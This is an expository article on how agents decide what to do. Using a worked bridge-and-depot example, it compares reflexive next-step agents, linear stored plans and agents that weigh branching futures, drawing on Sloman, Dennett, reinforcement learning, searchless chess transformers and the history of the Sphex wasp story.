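# Next steps, stored plans and branching futures: how agents decide what to do

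## Three ways of deciding what to do

An agent is a system that takes in information about its situation and acts on it. Animals and people are agents, and so are robots and many computer programs. They differ in how they get from information to action. A woodlouse crawling out of the light, a pianist playing a memorised piece and a chess player working out a combination all produce long sequences of orderly behaviour, but only the chess player does so by considering several possible futures and choosing among them. This difference interests philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists because it affects what an agent will do in a new situation.

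A few terms recur in all of these fields. A situation is whatever the agent faces when it chooses, including its own condition (a nearly flat battery, say), and an action is anything it can do there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Two agents can have the same policy even if one looks the action up in a table and the other computes for an hour to find it. A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict the results of an action it has not taken. A plan is an agent's internal representation of a course of action it has yet to carry out. A rollout is one imagined sequence of actions and their predicted results, so an agent needs a world model to produce one.

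The word "planning" can describe computation that doesn't produce a plan. *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on learning from reward, defines planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. In that sense, an agent could plan by running rollouts and adjusting its policy, then later act without having a plan.

### The bridge problem

For example, a robot stands at a fork and must reach a depot. It gains 10 points for getting there and loses 1 point for each step.

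Route A takes 2 steps. It goes through a door that locks behind the robot, then over a bridge. With probability 0.3 the bridge is up and the robot is stuck with nothing, since it can neither cross nor go back. Route B takes 6 steps and always works. A board at the fork shows whether the bridge is up or down, and reading it takes 1 step.

At the fork, the robot can take Route A, take Route B, or read the board. In one rollout, it goes through the door, finds the bridge down, crosses, and reaches the depot; in another, it goes through the door, finds the bridge up, and gets stuck. The problem specifies the world and the payoffs, but not the robot's internal workings. The robot might have no world model, it might have a route that somebody loaded into its memory, or it might be able to imagine both routes and compare them.

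### The three kinds

Each of those robots belongs to a different kind of agent:

- A next-step agent selects one action at a time and represents no sequence of future actions.
- An agent with a linear stored plan keeps in memory a single ordered sequence of actions, with no alternatives inside it, and carries that sequence out.
- An agent that compares branching futures represents one moment as followed by two or more alternative continuations, and compares them before it acts.

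These definitions are about what the agent represents, which can be hard to tell from its behaviour. A next-step agent may look farsighted because evolution or past experience has stored the long-run consequences of actions in its habits (cached foresight). In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a child who watches a weaverbird build its nest and then builds an identical one, using the same pieces of grass in the same order. Films of the two would seem to show the same process. Yet the bird apparently uses interlocking special-purpose routines, each with just enough information for its own part of the job, and very little of what happens in the child's brain need happen in the bird's.

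According to Dennett, the way to tell these agents apart is to put something abnormal in their path. His favorite example is an experiment in which Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. An animal that built dams by picturing the pond it wanted would presumably have left the loudspeakers alone.

One system can combine all three kinds. A commuter steers by reflex, follows a memorised route and, if a road is closed, thinks through two detours while still steering. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman describes such an architecture with three layers. Reactive mechanisms, which evolved first, respond automatically when triggered. Deliberative mechanisms consider possible futures and form plans. The third layer, meta-management, monitors the other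 two and partly redirects them. All three layers can run at the same time, and the higher ones do not always override the lower ones. Sloman adds a fast alarm system that can interrupt everything else. It has no time for elaborate inference, so it relies on pattern matching and will sometimes be wrong. Some animals may have only the first layer, or the first two.

It is therefore often better to ask which kind of process produced a particular action than which kind of agent a whole animal or program is.

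### Sloman's reactive and deliberative systems

These three kinds draw on two older classifications but match neither exactly. One is from *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), in which Sloman distinguishes systems by what they can represent.

A reactive system, in the sense Sloman finds useful, can sense and change both its surroundings and its own internal states. It cannot represent past or future situations that it does not sense, or sequences of actions it might take. Sloman includes behaviour-based robots, systems that run feed-forward neural networks (in which signals pass only from input to output), and the vast majority of living things. Such systems can still behave competently. Sloman reports being surprised to read, in a collection on artificial consciousness, that a purely reactive robot heading for a visible target would be helpless once an obstacle got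 in its way, having spent years teaching students how such robots go round obstacles.

Sloman calls a reactive system proto-deliberative when one pattern of sensory states triggers two or more responses at once and a competitive mechanism selects between them. For example, the sight of a threat might activate both fighting and fleeing in an animal. If the activation for fleeing is stronger, it suppresses the other and the animal runs. The animal chooses between actions it could take now, but it doesn't represent what would happen after either one. Sloman thinks such systems are probably common in insects and many vertebrates. The term dates from papers published in 2005, including Sloman and Chrisley's *More things than are dreamt of in your biology*.

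A fully deliberative system can represent sequences of possible actions, compare them, describe how they differ and choose between them. It can do the same with predictions and with explanations of what it has observed. Sloman's most important requirement is that all of these have "variable structures". One candidate may have two parts and another six, the parts may be related in different ways, and the system may construct new candidates instead of choosing from a fixed set. It may also store the chosen candidate for later use.

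That takes machinery that a proto-deliberative system doesn't need. The system has to construct representations that no sensor has triggered, hold on to them while it compares them, and keep them from having their usual effects. To prevent those effects, Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, proposes "encapsulated" modes of representation, which let the system work with information while blocking its normal uses. In the bridge problem, a robot that believes the bridge is up should not try to cross, and a robot that intends to go through the door starts its wheels. A robot that is only considering these possibilities needs to represent the raised bridge without believing it is raised, and the move through the door without making it. Sloman notes that storytelling, counterfactual reasoning and explaining past events also need encapsulation.

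It can be hard to establish that an animal has any of this. In *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics*, Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) discuss human abilities that they trace to something evolutionarily old and largely unexplained, including thinking about complex action sequences and comparing alternatives before executing them. They mention the spider *Portia*, which sometimes pounces on its prey from above. It scans its surroundings for a while and in some cases then takes a roundabout route through places it could not see while scanning, losing sight of the prey for part of the way. Sloman and colleagues think this suggests, but does not prove, that the spider builds some representation of a three-dimensional world containing things it does not currently sense. Even proof of that would not show that the spider compared two routes.

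Sloman complains that researchers use "reactive" and "deliberative" inconsistently. Some restrict "reactive" to systems with no internal state. Sloman objects that such systems could not learn or change their goals, so this definition would exclude even the simplest organisms. Others apply "deliberative" to what Sloman calls proto-deliberative systems, including simple organisms that select between options activated in a neural net.

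These labels need clear definitions because different meanings lead to different predictions. Suppose two biologists agree that an insect "deliberates". If one means that fighting and fleeing compete inside it, then the insect will still have only those two responses when a threat calls for a third. If the other means that it builds and compares sequences of actions, it might come up with the third response by itself. The biologists disagree about what the insect can do, perhaps without noticing. "Reactive" is ambiguous too. A finding that a program is "purely reactive" could mean that it has no memory or that it has no foresight, and a program can easily have memory without foresight. The distinctions also matter to designers, since a mechanism for picking the strongest of several signals is far easier to build than a workspace for assembling and comparing plans. Sloman proposes spelling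 out the requirements for each design. *Requirements for a Fully Deliberative Architecture*, a working paper that Sloman cites as still unpublished in 2010, describes fully deliberative systems and a collection of intermediate cases.

The linear stored plan is an intermediate case. Proto-deliberative systems are next-step agents, and a fully deliberative system compares branching futures when it chooses between courses of action. An agent running a stored plan represents a sequence of actions, which a reactive system in Sloman's sense cannot do, but it does not compare that sequence with alternatives. Sloman also points out that all of these mechanisms have to be implemented in reactive ones. Even a machine that searches through thousands of plans does so by a series of small triggered steps, so an agent with reactive parts is not necessarily reactive as a whole.

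### Dennett's ladder

The other classification, Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test, starts from evolution. On every floor, something generates candidates and something tests them, but the floors differ in where the testing happens.

Darwinian creatures are at the lowest level of Dennett's scheme. Mutation and recombination produce varied organisms with built-in behaviour, and the worse designs die off. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, can adjust their behaviour during their own lives. They try out actions one by one, and positive or negative signals from the environment change how likely they are to repeat each action. This works well unless an early error is fatal.

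Popperian creatures first test their options internally and discard the worst before trying any in the world. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, on the top floor, are named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a well-designed tool, such as a pair of scissors, is a product of intelligence and also makes its user more intelligent. Gregorian creatures test their options internally with tools that other individuals invented, most importantly words.

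The Popperian floor matters most for comparing futures. The inner test is only worth having if the creature has what Dennett calls an inner environment, which must contain a lot of information about the outer one. It doesn't have to be a replica, and Dennett remarks that if it were, the little hot stove in your head would burn the little finger you put on it. In *Kinds of Minds*, he makes the same point with pilots. A flight simulator lets them safely make mistakes that would otherwise be fatal, but a book describing the contingencies they might meet would also be Popperian, and far better than trial and error in a real plane. World models likewise take many forms, since anything that yields usable predictions can serve as one.

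Dennett counts mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates as Popperian, because they all use general information about their environment to sort their options before acting. If any creatures are purely Skinnerian, he expects them to be simple invertebrates. Human beings are Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian at once.

The entry requirement is low, though, so a creature can rank high on Dennett's ladder without doing anything that Sloman would call fully deliberative. Dennett sorts creatures by where a bad idea gets eliminated, whereas Sloman sorts systems by what they can represent. One of the inner filters Dennett describes is the body's own reaction to a contemplated act, such as nausea, vertigo or trembling. A crawling infant refuses to venture onto strong glass over a visible drop, even when its mother beckons from the other side and it has never fallen. A rat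 that eats a new food and then vomits because of an injected drug avoids that food afterwards. The infant and the rat both screen an action before performing it, but neither has to represent a second action following the first, so both could be next-step agents.

Dennett later conceded some of this in a reply to a critic, *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018). He calls all four creatures deliberately oversimplified "cartoons or caricatures" and describes animals that fall between the Skinnerian and the Popperian. He now places the rat with its food aversion among these animals. Its mechanism has a Popperian rationale but relies so mindlessly on smell that an experimenter can easily trick the rat. Dennett treats the mechanism as a less demanding substitute for a model with more comprehension.

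Dennett holds that Popperian creatures need not understand the models they use. In *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018), the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck raises a hard problem for this view. She asks what selects among the model's outputs if the animal is not checking a prediction by actually behaving and has no inner judge to evaluate the results. The question applies to any agent that compares futures, because an agent that produces several rollouts also needs some way to rank them.

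Dennett sketches an answer in which rudimentary Popperian creatures rank options by the feelings each one immediately arouses, and drop anticipated actions that have a bad "smell". That seems plausible for a single act such as stepping off a ledge. It is less clear how immediate aversion could rank a short route that might be blocked by a locked door against a long one that is certain to work. The robot in the bridge problem can compare its options more easily because its payoffs are given as numbers.

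## Agents that choose only the next step

The simplest robot that could stand at the fork is a next-step agent, which has no routes to rank. There are four main ways to build one:

- A fixed reflex ties one response to one trigger, as in a robot that turns left at every fork.
- Competing reflexes, as in the systems that Sloman calls proto-deliberative, leave the choice to whichever response is strongest.
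- A greedy rule scores the immediate result of each available action and picks the highest score. It may have to predict one step ahead, but never two.
- A learned policy or value table holds an action for each situation, or a score for each action, and experience adjusts the entries.

### Reflexes and greedy rules

Suppose the depot is straight across the water, and the robot always takes the step that brings it closest to the depot. Going through the door brings it closer than starting along Route B, so it goes through the door.

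Suppose someone tells the robot at the fork that the bridge is up. The robot may store this fact, but its rule only compares distances to the depot after one step, and the far side of the door is equally close whether the bridge is up or down. So the robot goes through, the door locks, it spends a second step failing to cross, and it ends with minus 2 points. Route B would have earned it 4 points (10 minus 1 for each of 6 steps). A greedy rule that counts points instead of distance wouldn't help either, because every first step loses 1 point and the rule scores them all equally.

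A next-step agent can still get round most simple obstacles without foresight. A robot can do this by heading for the target when the way is clear and following the edge of whatever is in the way when it isn't. If it also remembers which way it last turned, it won't keep turning back and forth in front of a wall.

Next-step agents can also handle many goals. In 1993 Toby Tyrrell built a simulated world in which a small omnivore has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs, keep clean, get home to sleep and find mates. Its senses are poor, and its score is the number of times it mates in its life. The best of the five mechanisms Tyrrell tried was a network in which every need constantly adds support to the actions that serve it, and the animal takes the action with the most support. This allows compromises, such as a move that serves two needs at once.

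In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson then beat that network with a simpler design, which attends to its most urgent active drive and mostly ignores the rest. On every cycle it checks whether something more urgent has come up. The design isn't a pure next-step agent, since it includes some short fixed sequences of actions. But most of its competence comes from priorities and triggers, and it copes with a hostile world without simulating that world.

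The bridge problem is harder for such agents because the door locks. A robot that bumps into a wall can try something else, but this one discovers its mistake too late to correct it. A designer could fix the greedy rule by replacing straight-line distance with the number of steps that actually remain, given the position of the bridge. The robot would then choose Route B when the bridge is up without looking any further ahead, but someone or something would have to supply the step counts.

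### Cached foresight

Model-free reinforcement learning gets the numbers from experience. "Model-free" means that the agent learns what its actions are worth without learning to predict what they lead to. In a common version called Q-learning, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The number is its estimate of all the points it will collect from then on. After every step the agent corrects the estimate:

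Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the situation the agent has just reached. The maximum is the best stored value among the actions a′ it could take there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves. (Many versions also multiply the maximum by a discount factor, so that distant rewards count for less. The bridge problem doesn't need one.)

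Suppose every entry starts at 0, α is 1, and the robot walks Route B repeatedly. On the first trip, the robot stores 10 − 1 = 9 for the last step. On the second trip, the fifth step leads to a place with a stored value of 9, so the robot stores 9 − 1 = 8 for the fifth step. The correct values spread back one step per trip, and after six trips the first step of Route B has its correct value of 4, even though the robot has never looked ahead from the fork to the depot.

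Route A takes more trips to learn because its result varies. We assume that someone carries the robot back whenever it gets stuck. With a small α, the entries settle near averages. The attempt to cross earns 9 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, which averages 6, so the step through the door is worth about 5. The other route is worth 4, so the robot goes through the door.

If someone tells the robot that the bridge is up, the robot is in a different situation, with entries of −2 for the door and 4 for Route B, so it takes Route B. It avoids the trap that caught the greedy robot while still choosing one step at a time, by looking up two numbers. Those numbers are cached foresight, which the robot acquired by walking the routes.

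The drawback is that a stored value leaves out the reasons for it. A value of 5 could describe a risky two-step route or a safe five-step one. Suppose workmen add 8 steps to Route B overnight. The route now takes 14 steps and is worth −4, but the robot's table still lists it as 4. On a morning when the robot knows the bridge is up, it takes Route B and loses 4 points, when even choosing the door would have lost it only 2. Telling the robot about the roadworks wouldn't help, because its table doesn't record how long each route is. If the new stretch comes just before the depot, the entry at the fork won't begin to change until the sixth trip. An agent with a map could correct the map and recalculate the values before leaving.

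The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies between caching and simulation. For each situation s, the agent stores how many times it can expect to visit every other situation s′ afterwards if it goes on behaving as it usually does. It learns these numbers, written M(s, s′), by much the same kind of update as before, with visits in place of points. To get the value of a situation, it multiplies the expected visits by the current rewards R(s′) and adds up the results:

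V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

In the bridge problem, such a robot would in effect store that Route A brings 2 steps and 0.7 arrivals at the depot on average, and that Route B brings 6 steps and 1 arrival. If the reward for a delivery rises from 10 points to 20, the Q-learning robot still has 5 and 4 in its table, so it still prefers Route A. The successor robot calculates 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 for Route A and 20 − 6 = 14 for Route B, and switches to Route B without walking either route again. When the workmen lengthen Route B, however, its stored 6 steps are out of date, just as the Q-learner's values are. It can therefore respond at once to a change in rewards, but not to a change in the routes. It counts as a next-step agent because it stores only totals at the fork, not the order of events.

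### The dispute over universal plans

A planning program can also fill in such a table in advance, without experience, as Schoppers proposed in 1987 in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. Earlier planners took one starting state and planned for one course of events. Schoppers's planner takes only a goal and specifies a reaction for every situation it anticipates. If someone sabotages the robot's work, the plan already includes a reaction to the resulting situation. Despite its name, a universal plan is a policy. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes it as a function that determines what to do next after each step, without generating a sequence of actions.

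Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that the table would be too big. If a robot has *n* sensors, each either on or off, and any combination of readings can occur, then there are 2ⁿ situations. If the robot also has *a* actuators that it can switch on or off, it has 2ᵃ combinations of actions in each situation, so there are (2ᵃ) to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans.

Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could store these plans. There are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits with g two-input gates. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. Ten sensors give about a thousand situations, and thirty give about a billion. Even a circuit that only signals whether to act needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates.

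This argument is about the average universal plan, and useful ones might be much simpler. Ginsberg doubted that, using Schoppers's example of a baby who keeps knocking over a robot's blocks. A person whose first block has moved for the second time might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom instead of simply putting the block back again. The best choice depends on details such as whose baby it is. Ginsberg accepted approximate universal plans for things like walking and video games, but he rejected the idea that an agent could work out its response to everything beforehand and never have to think on the spot.

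Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same counting argument would prove vision impossible, since computing an arbitrary function of an image takes a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman expected the relation between perception and action to have structure too.

Ginsberg had offered the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements. In one day Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of blocks it is shown. Its control circuit has 152 gates, and he demonstrated it on a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead keeps a handful of movable visual markers. It uses one to mark the block to copy next, another to find a block with the same letter, and a third to find the top of any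 pile on that block. It moves the pile onto the table one block at a time, puts the matching block on the new stack, moves the first marker up and starts again. It never represents the rest of the scene, so most of the differences between the 10⁵⁶ arrangements don't affect what it does.

Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors made for that problem, such as one that reported how much of the word was finished. This complaint mostly doesn't apply to Blockhead, because its markers are general-purpose, and their positions serve as a memory that a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense doesn't have. But Blockhead can undo any move it makes when stacking blocks, so it never needs to know where a move will lead three steps later. We can therefore learn little from its success about worlds where some moves can't be undone, such as going through a door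 that locks. Chapman thought that many tasks require making and using plans, and called reactive systems "inherently myopic".

Schoppers and Ginsberg ended up closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) said universal plans trade space for time, with the agent storing more so that it can respond faster. He thought both extremes of this trade-off were undesirable and argued only for somewhat more storage. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching plans, which cover some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. The remaining question, an empirical one, was how much of a hard problem a cache of practical size can cover.

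### Chess without search

Ginsberg had named chess as a problem where a table would fail. Moving one piece by one square can change the best move, so there seemed to be no way to compress the table. Thirty-five years later, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) in effect tested this claim in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

Researchers took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing on a single processor. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers). To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the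 highest score, without building a tree of possible continuations.

This network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Against other programs it was rated only 2299, about 400 points below the Stockfish version used to train it. A player 200 Elo points ahead can expect to score about three quarters of the points. The network can't have memorised its moves, because it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Chess evidently has enough structure for a modest cache to cover much of the game, which Ginsberg had seen no reason to believe.

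The network also had a weakness typical of next-step agents. In a position with several winning moves, it might start on one way of winning, switch to another on the next move and never finish the game, because it had no record of what it was doing. Ruoss and colleagues had to work around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five looked certain to win and Stockfish agreed, so the network's results include a little help from search.

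Searchless networks have improved since. The network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reached a rating of 2466 in a tournament that rated the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299, and it used about a third of the computation per move. It had learned from games in which an engine chose its moves by search. Miłosz and colleagues trained a network of this type further by having it play against itself without any search. Much like the bridge robot, it learned by comparing the value of the position it had reached with its stored value for the previous position. Its accuracy on puzzles with a forced checkmate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%, but its playing strength barely changed. A network can therefore improve a little without search, though this one had first learned from games played with search.

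Unfamiliar positions are a harder test. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's best moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last, behind versions of an engine that supports the variant. About 99% of its moves in Chess960 and 96% in Horde were legal, but its ability to choose good moves from the legal ones carried over badly.

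The same network, however, was rated about as highly in Chess960 as in ordinary chess when it played the mixture of people and bots on a public server. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way wherever the pieces start, while people rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the change hurts them as it does the network. The network was already fairly weak, rated about 1550, and a stronger one might be less affected by the change.

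A cache also can't use extra time to find better moves. Ginsberg proposed that behaviour is cognitive if the agent can do better by spending more mental effort. A network without search doesn't meet that standard, because it gives the same answer however much time it has. Adding search makes a large difference. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network was rated 1,658 when it played straight from its policy and 3,251 when it ran 100,000 searches per move.

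The chess results partly support both sides of the old dispute. A suitably compressed table of responses can replace planning during the game and still play at master strength, but it depends on years of planning that Stockfish did beforehand.

### World models in capable agents

A chess network's only goal is to win, but an agent that can pursue many goals may need more than a good cache. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world can serve as its own model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a theorem that counts against this view for agents with a wide enough range of skills.

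The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and rules that don't change over time. The agent can observe every state and reach it from any other. It receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of stages in it. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. So δ is the maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent.

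Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which it chooses. Suppose a robot has a 0.7 probability of crossing a bridge on each attempt, and someone carries it back after every failure so that it can try again. The robot must choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts: cross more than k times, or cross at most k times. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching at around k = 70. The switching point reveals the success probability, even if nobody can find that number inside the robot. With δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees that the error in the estimated probability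 is below 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and below 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Agents that are good at longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about their world.

A second theorem covers short-sighted agents, which only have to be good at goals they must achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues construct an agent of this kind that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so it doesn't need a world model and its behaviour carries no information about those probabilities.

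Real agents are rarely competent at everything, so Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as they learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that choose partly at random, although the models recovered from partly random agents are less accurate.

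The theorem doesn't cover the bridge robot, which has only one goal. The 5 and 4 in its table of values aren't enough to work out the probability that the bridge is down. For the theorem to apply, the table would need good entries for a great many goals, and the whole table would then be enough to work out how the robot's world works.

The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's policy, regardless of how the agent computes it. If a robot with a table and a robot that imagines many futures have the same policy, the theorem yields the same world model from both. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains such a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An outside observer can extract the model by asking thousands of questions, but the agent itself may have no way to consult it when the workmen lengthen Route B. To find out whether an agent simulates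 anything when it chooses, one has to examine its internal workings, or change the world and see how quickly its choices adjust.

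## Linear stored plans

Somebody could load a route into the bridge robot's memory as a list: forward, left, forward, forward, right, forward. Unlike a table of values, this list records several actions in the order the robot will carry them out. To run this linear plan, the robot needs only the list and a counter to track its place.

People who speak of a "fixed plan" often run together three properties: having one sequence, having it stored, and carrying it out without looking. These can come apart:

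- A driver who works out a route for one trip and then forgets it has a single sequence, but not a stored plan.
- A pilot's emergency checklist is a stored plan, but it isn't linear if it contains a line such as "if the engine restarts, go to step 9".
- A pianist playing a memorised piece has one stored sequence, yet listens while playing and adjusts to the piano and the hall.

The pianist plays in a closed loop: new observations change the actions. In an open loop they don't, as when a washing machine rinses for ten minutes however dirty the water is. A loop can also be open at one level and closed at another. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock describes a plan for making coffee: walk to the kitchen door, walk to the espresso machine, prepare a cup. The order of these actions is fixed before the walk begins, but the walker decides where to put each foot while walking.

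### What a sequence adds

Someone typing "banana" types *a* three times, followed by *n* the first two times and a space the third. If each letter triggered the next, the typist would not know when to stop. The typist knows by keeping track of their place in the word. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues had no record of its place in a sequence when it kept switching between ways of winning.

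A sequence can also include actions whose benefit comes only later. The first step of Route B loses the robot a point and is worth taking only because of the five steps after it. Cached foresight can produce the same step, but the Q-learning robot needed six trips to learn its value. A robot with Route B in memory takes the step on its first trip, provided that whoever supplied the route got it right.

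In the early twentieth century, American behaviourists explained sequences of movements as chains of reflexes, in which the sensations caused by one movement trigger the next. The neurophysiologist Karl Lashley rejected this explanation in 1951. Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007), in *The problem of serial order in behavior*, list three lines of evidence that Lashley used. Movements can continue when sensory feedback is interrupted. Some sequences are too quick for feedback from one element to trigger the next, and *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* gives typing and playing an instrument as examples. People also make errors that involve something they were going to do later. A typist who writes "hte" for "the" must have had the *h* ready before pressing the *t*.

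The argument from speed rules out a chain that runs through the senses, but not one inside the nervous system, where each command sets off the next without waiting for the body. The errors count against the internal chain too, since they suggest that several elements are ready at once. So does the later finding, cited by Rosenbaum and colleagues, that people can take longer to start a sequence when it is longer or more complex. Rosenbaum and colleagues stress that an agent can have a plan and still use feedback, so none of this implies that skilled movement runs open loop.

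Lashley also thought that such plans are hierarchical, with parts inside parts. One piece of evidence is a slip by a sports announcer who means "two outs and one run" but says "two out and one runs". The misplaced *s* is pronounced as a *z*, which is right for "runs" but would be wrong for "outs". The speaker apparently planned a plural ending and settled its sound only after attaching it to a word. A hierarchical plan differs from a branching future, though both can be drawn as trees, because the agent means to carry out all the parts of the plan rather than choose among them.

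People also reuse their plans, which can lead to unnecessary movements. In an experiment by Jax and Rosenbaum, participants moved a hand-held marker to targets on a screen, sometimes around an obstacle. When a trial without the obstacle followed one with it, they often still made a detour, even though the target was in a new direction. Rosenbaum and colleagues conclude that people make a new movement plan by altering the last one instead of starting from scratch, so the new plan can keep features it no longer needs.

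### Fixed plans in the bridge problem

A robot that follows Route A ends with 10 − 2 = 8 points if the bridge is down and −2 if it is up. On average the plan is worth

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5.0

Route B is worth 4 whatever state the bridge is in. The best fixed plan is therefore Route A, which the Q-learning robot also ended up choosing.

A fixed plan can include reading the board, but the robot gains nothing from it because it does the same thing next whatever the board shows. The plan is worth 4 if the next step is to take Route A and 3 if it is to take Route B.

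In some worlds, though, a fixed sequence of actions is as good as any plan can be. If the agent knows its starting situation and the exact result of every action, and nothing else changes the world, any policy will take it through a single sequence of actions, however many cases the policy covers. The agent could write that sequence down in advance, carry it out without observing anything and get the same result. If the bridge were always down, for example, Route A would be worth 8 and reading the board would waste a point. A fixed sequence also works as well as any other plan when chance is involved, as long as the same actions would be best whatever happened.

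Pollock notes that designers of planning programs traditionally assumed that the planner has all the relevant knowledge when it starts, and that nothing important happens except through the agent's own actions. Neither assumption is true of ordinary life. Pollock's plan for feeding a cat is to open a can, put the food in a bowl and put the bowl in front of the cat. This usually works, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose or is frightened of the dishwasher. Nobody can list all the exceptions, and Pollock thinks plans fail more often because of what the planner didn't know than because of false beliefs.

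The usual remedy is replanning, in which the agent drops the rest of its plan and makes a new one from the present situation. The agent must first notice that something has gone wrong, which early robots did by checking the conditions that each remaining step needed. How much replanning helps depends on what the agent can still do by then. When the bridge robot takes Route A and finds the bridge up, replanning doesn't help because the door has locked, so the value of Route A is still 5.0.

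Now suppose the door doesn't lock. After the failed attempt to cross, the robot can go back through the door in one step and take Route B in six. It reaches the depot after 9 steps and ends with 1 point instead of −2. Route A with replanning is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, so replanning adds 0.9 points.

Replanning also doesn't give the robot a reason to find things out. If the robot had read the board, it could make a new plan based on the answer. But a planner that compares only fixed sequences will never choose to read it, because every sequence that begins with reading the board scores one point less than the same sequence without it. Reading the board helps only if the robot can act differently depending on the answer, and a linear plan can't represent that.

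### The wasp that repeats itself

The digger wasp *Sphex* provides the standard example of a mindless routine. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She then goes in to check the burrow, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In the version the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, and on one occasion she did this forty times. Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that only seems intelligent.

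Even if the story were accurate, it would describe a wasp that behaves like a next-step agent, not one running a stored plan open loop. Wooldridge's wasp goes inside whenever there is a cricket at the entrance, with no memory of having just been in. If she were following a stored plan open loop, she would come out and go through the motions of pulling in a cricket that was no longer there. Instead, she sees that the cricket has moved and fetches it. A simple counter for her place in the sequence would stop the repetition.

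The story also misrepresents real wasps, as *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) shows by tracing it to its origin. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. A few lines later, he described another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on a related species, and their wasp gave up the extra visit after four to seven repetitions. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although a popular book of 1931, which was probably his source, mentioned it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

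Later experiments gave mixed results too. Baerends (1941) got up to twenty repetitions from one species of *Ammophila* wasp, and Teschner (1959) got no more than three or four from another. Jane Brockmann (1985) ran the most systematic test, moving the prey to fifteen places around the nest of each of 31 wasps. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five stopped looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

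The visit may also have a purpose. Teschner's wasps sometimes used it to turn round, so they had to learn a new way of turning to skip it. Brockmann thought that the repetition kept the wasps from pulling prey in backwards and getting it stuck in the nest.

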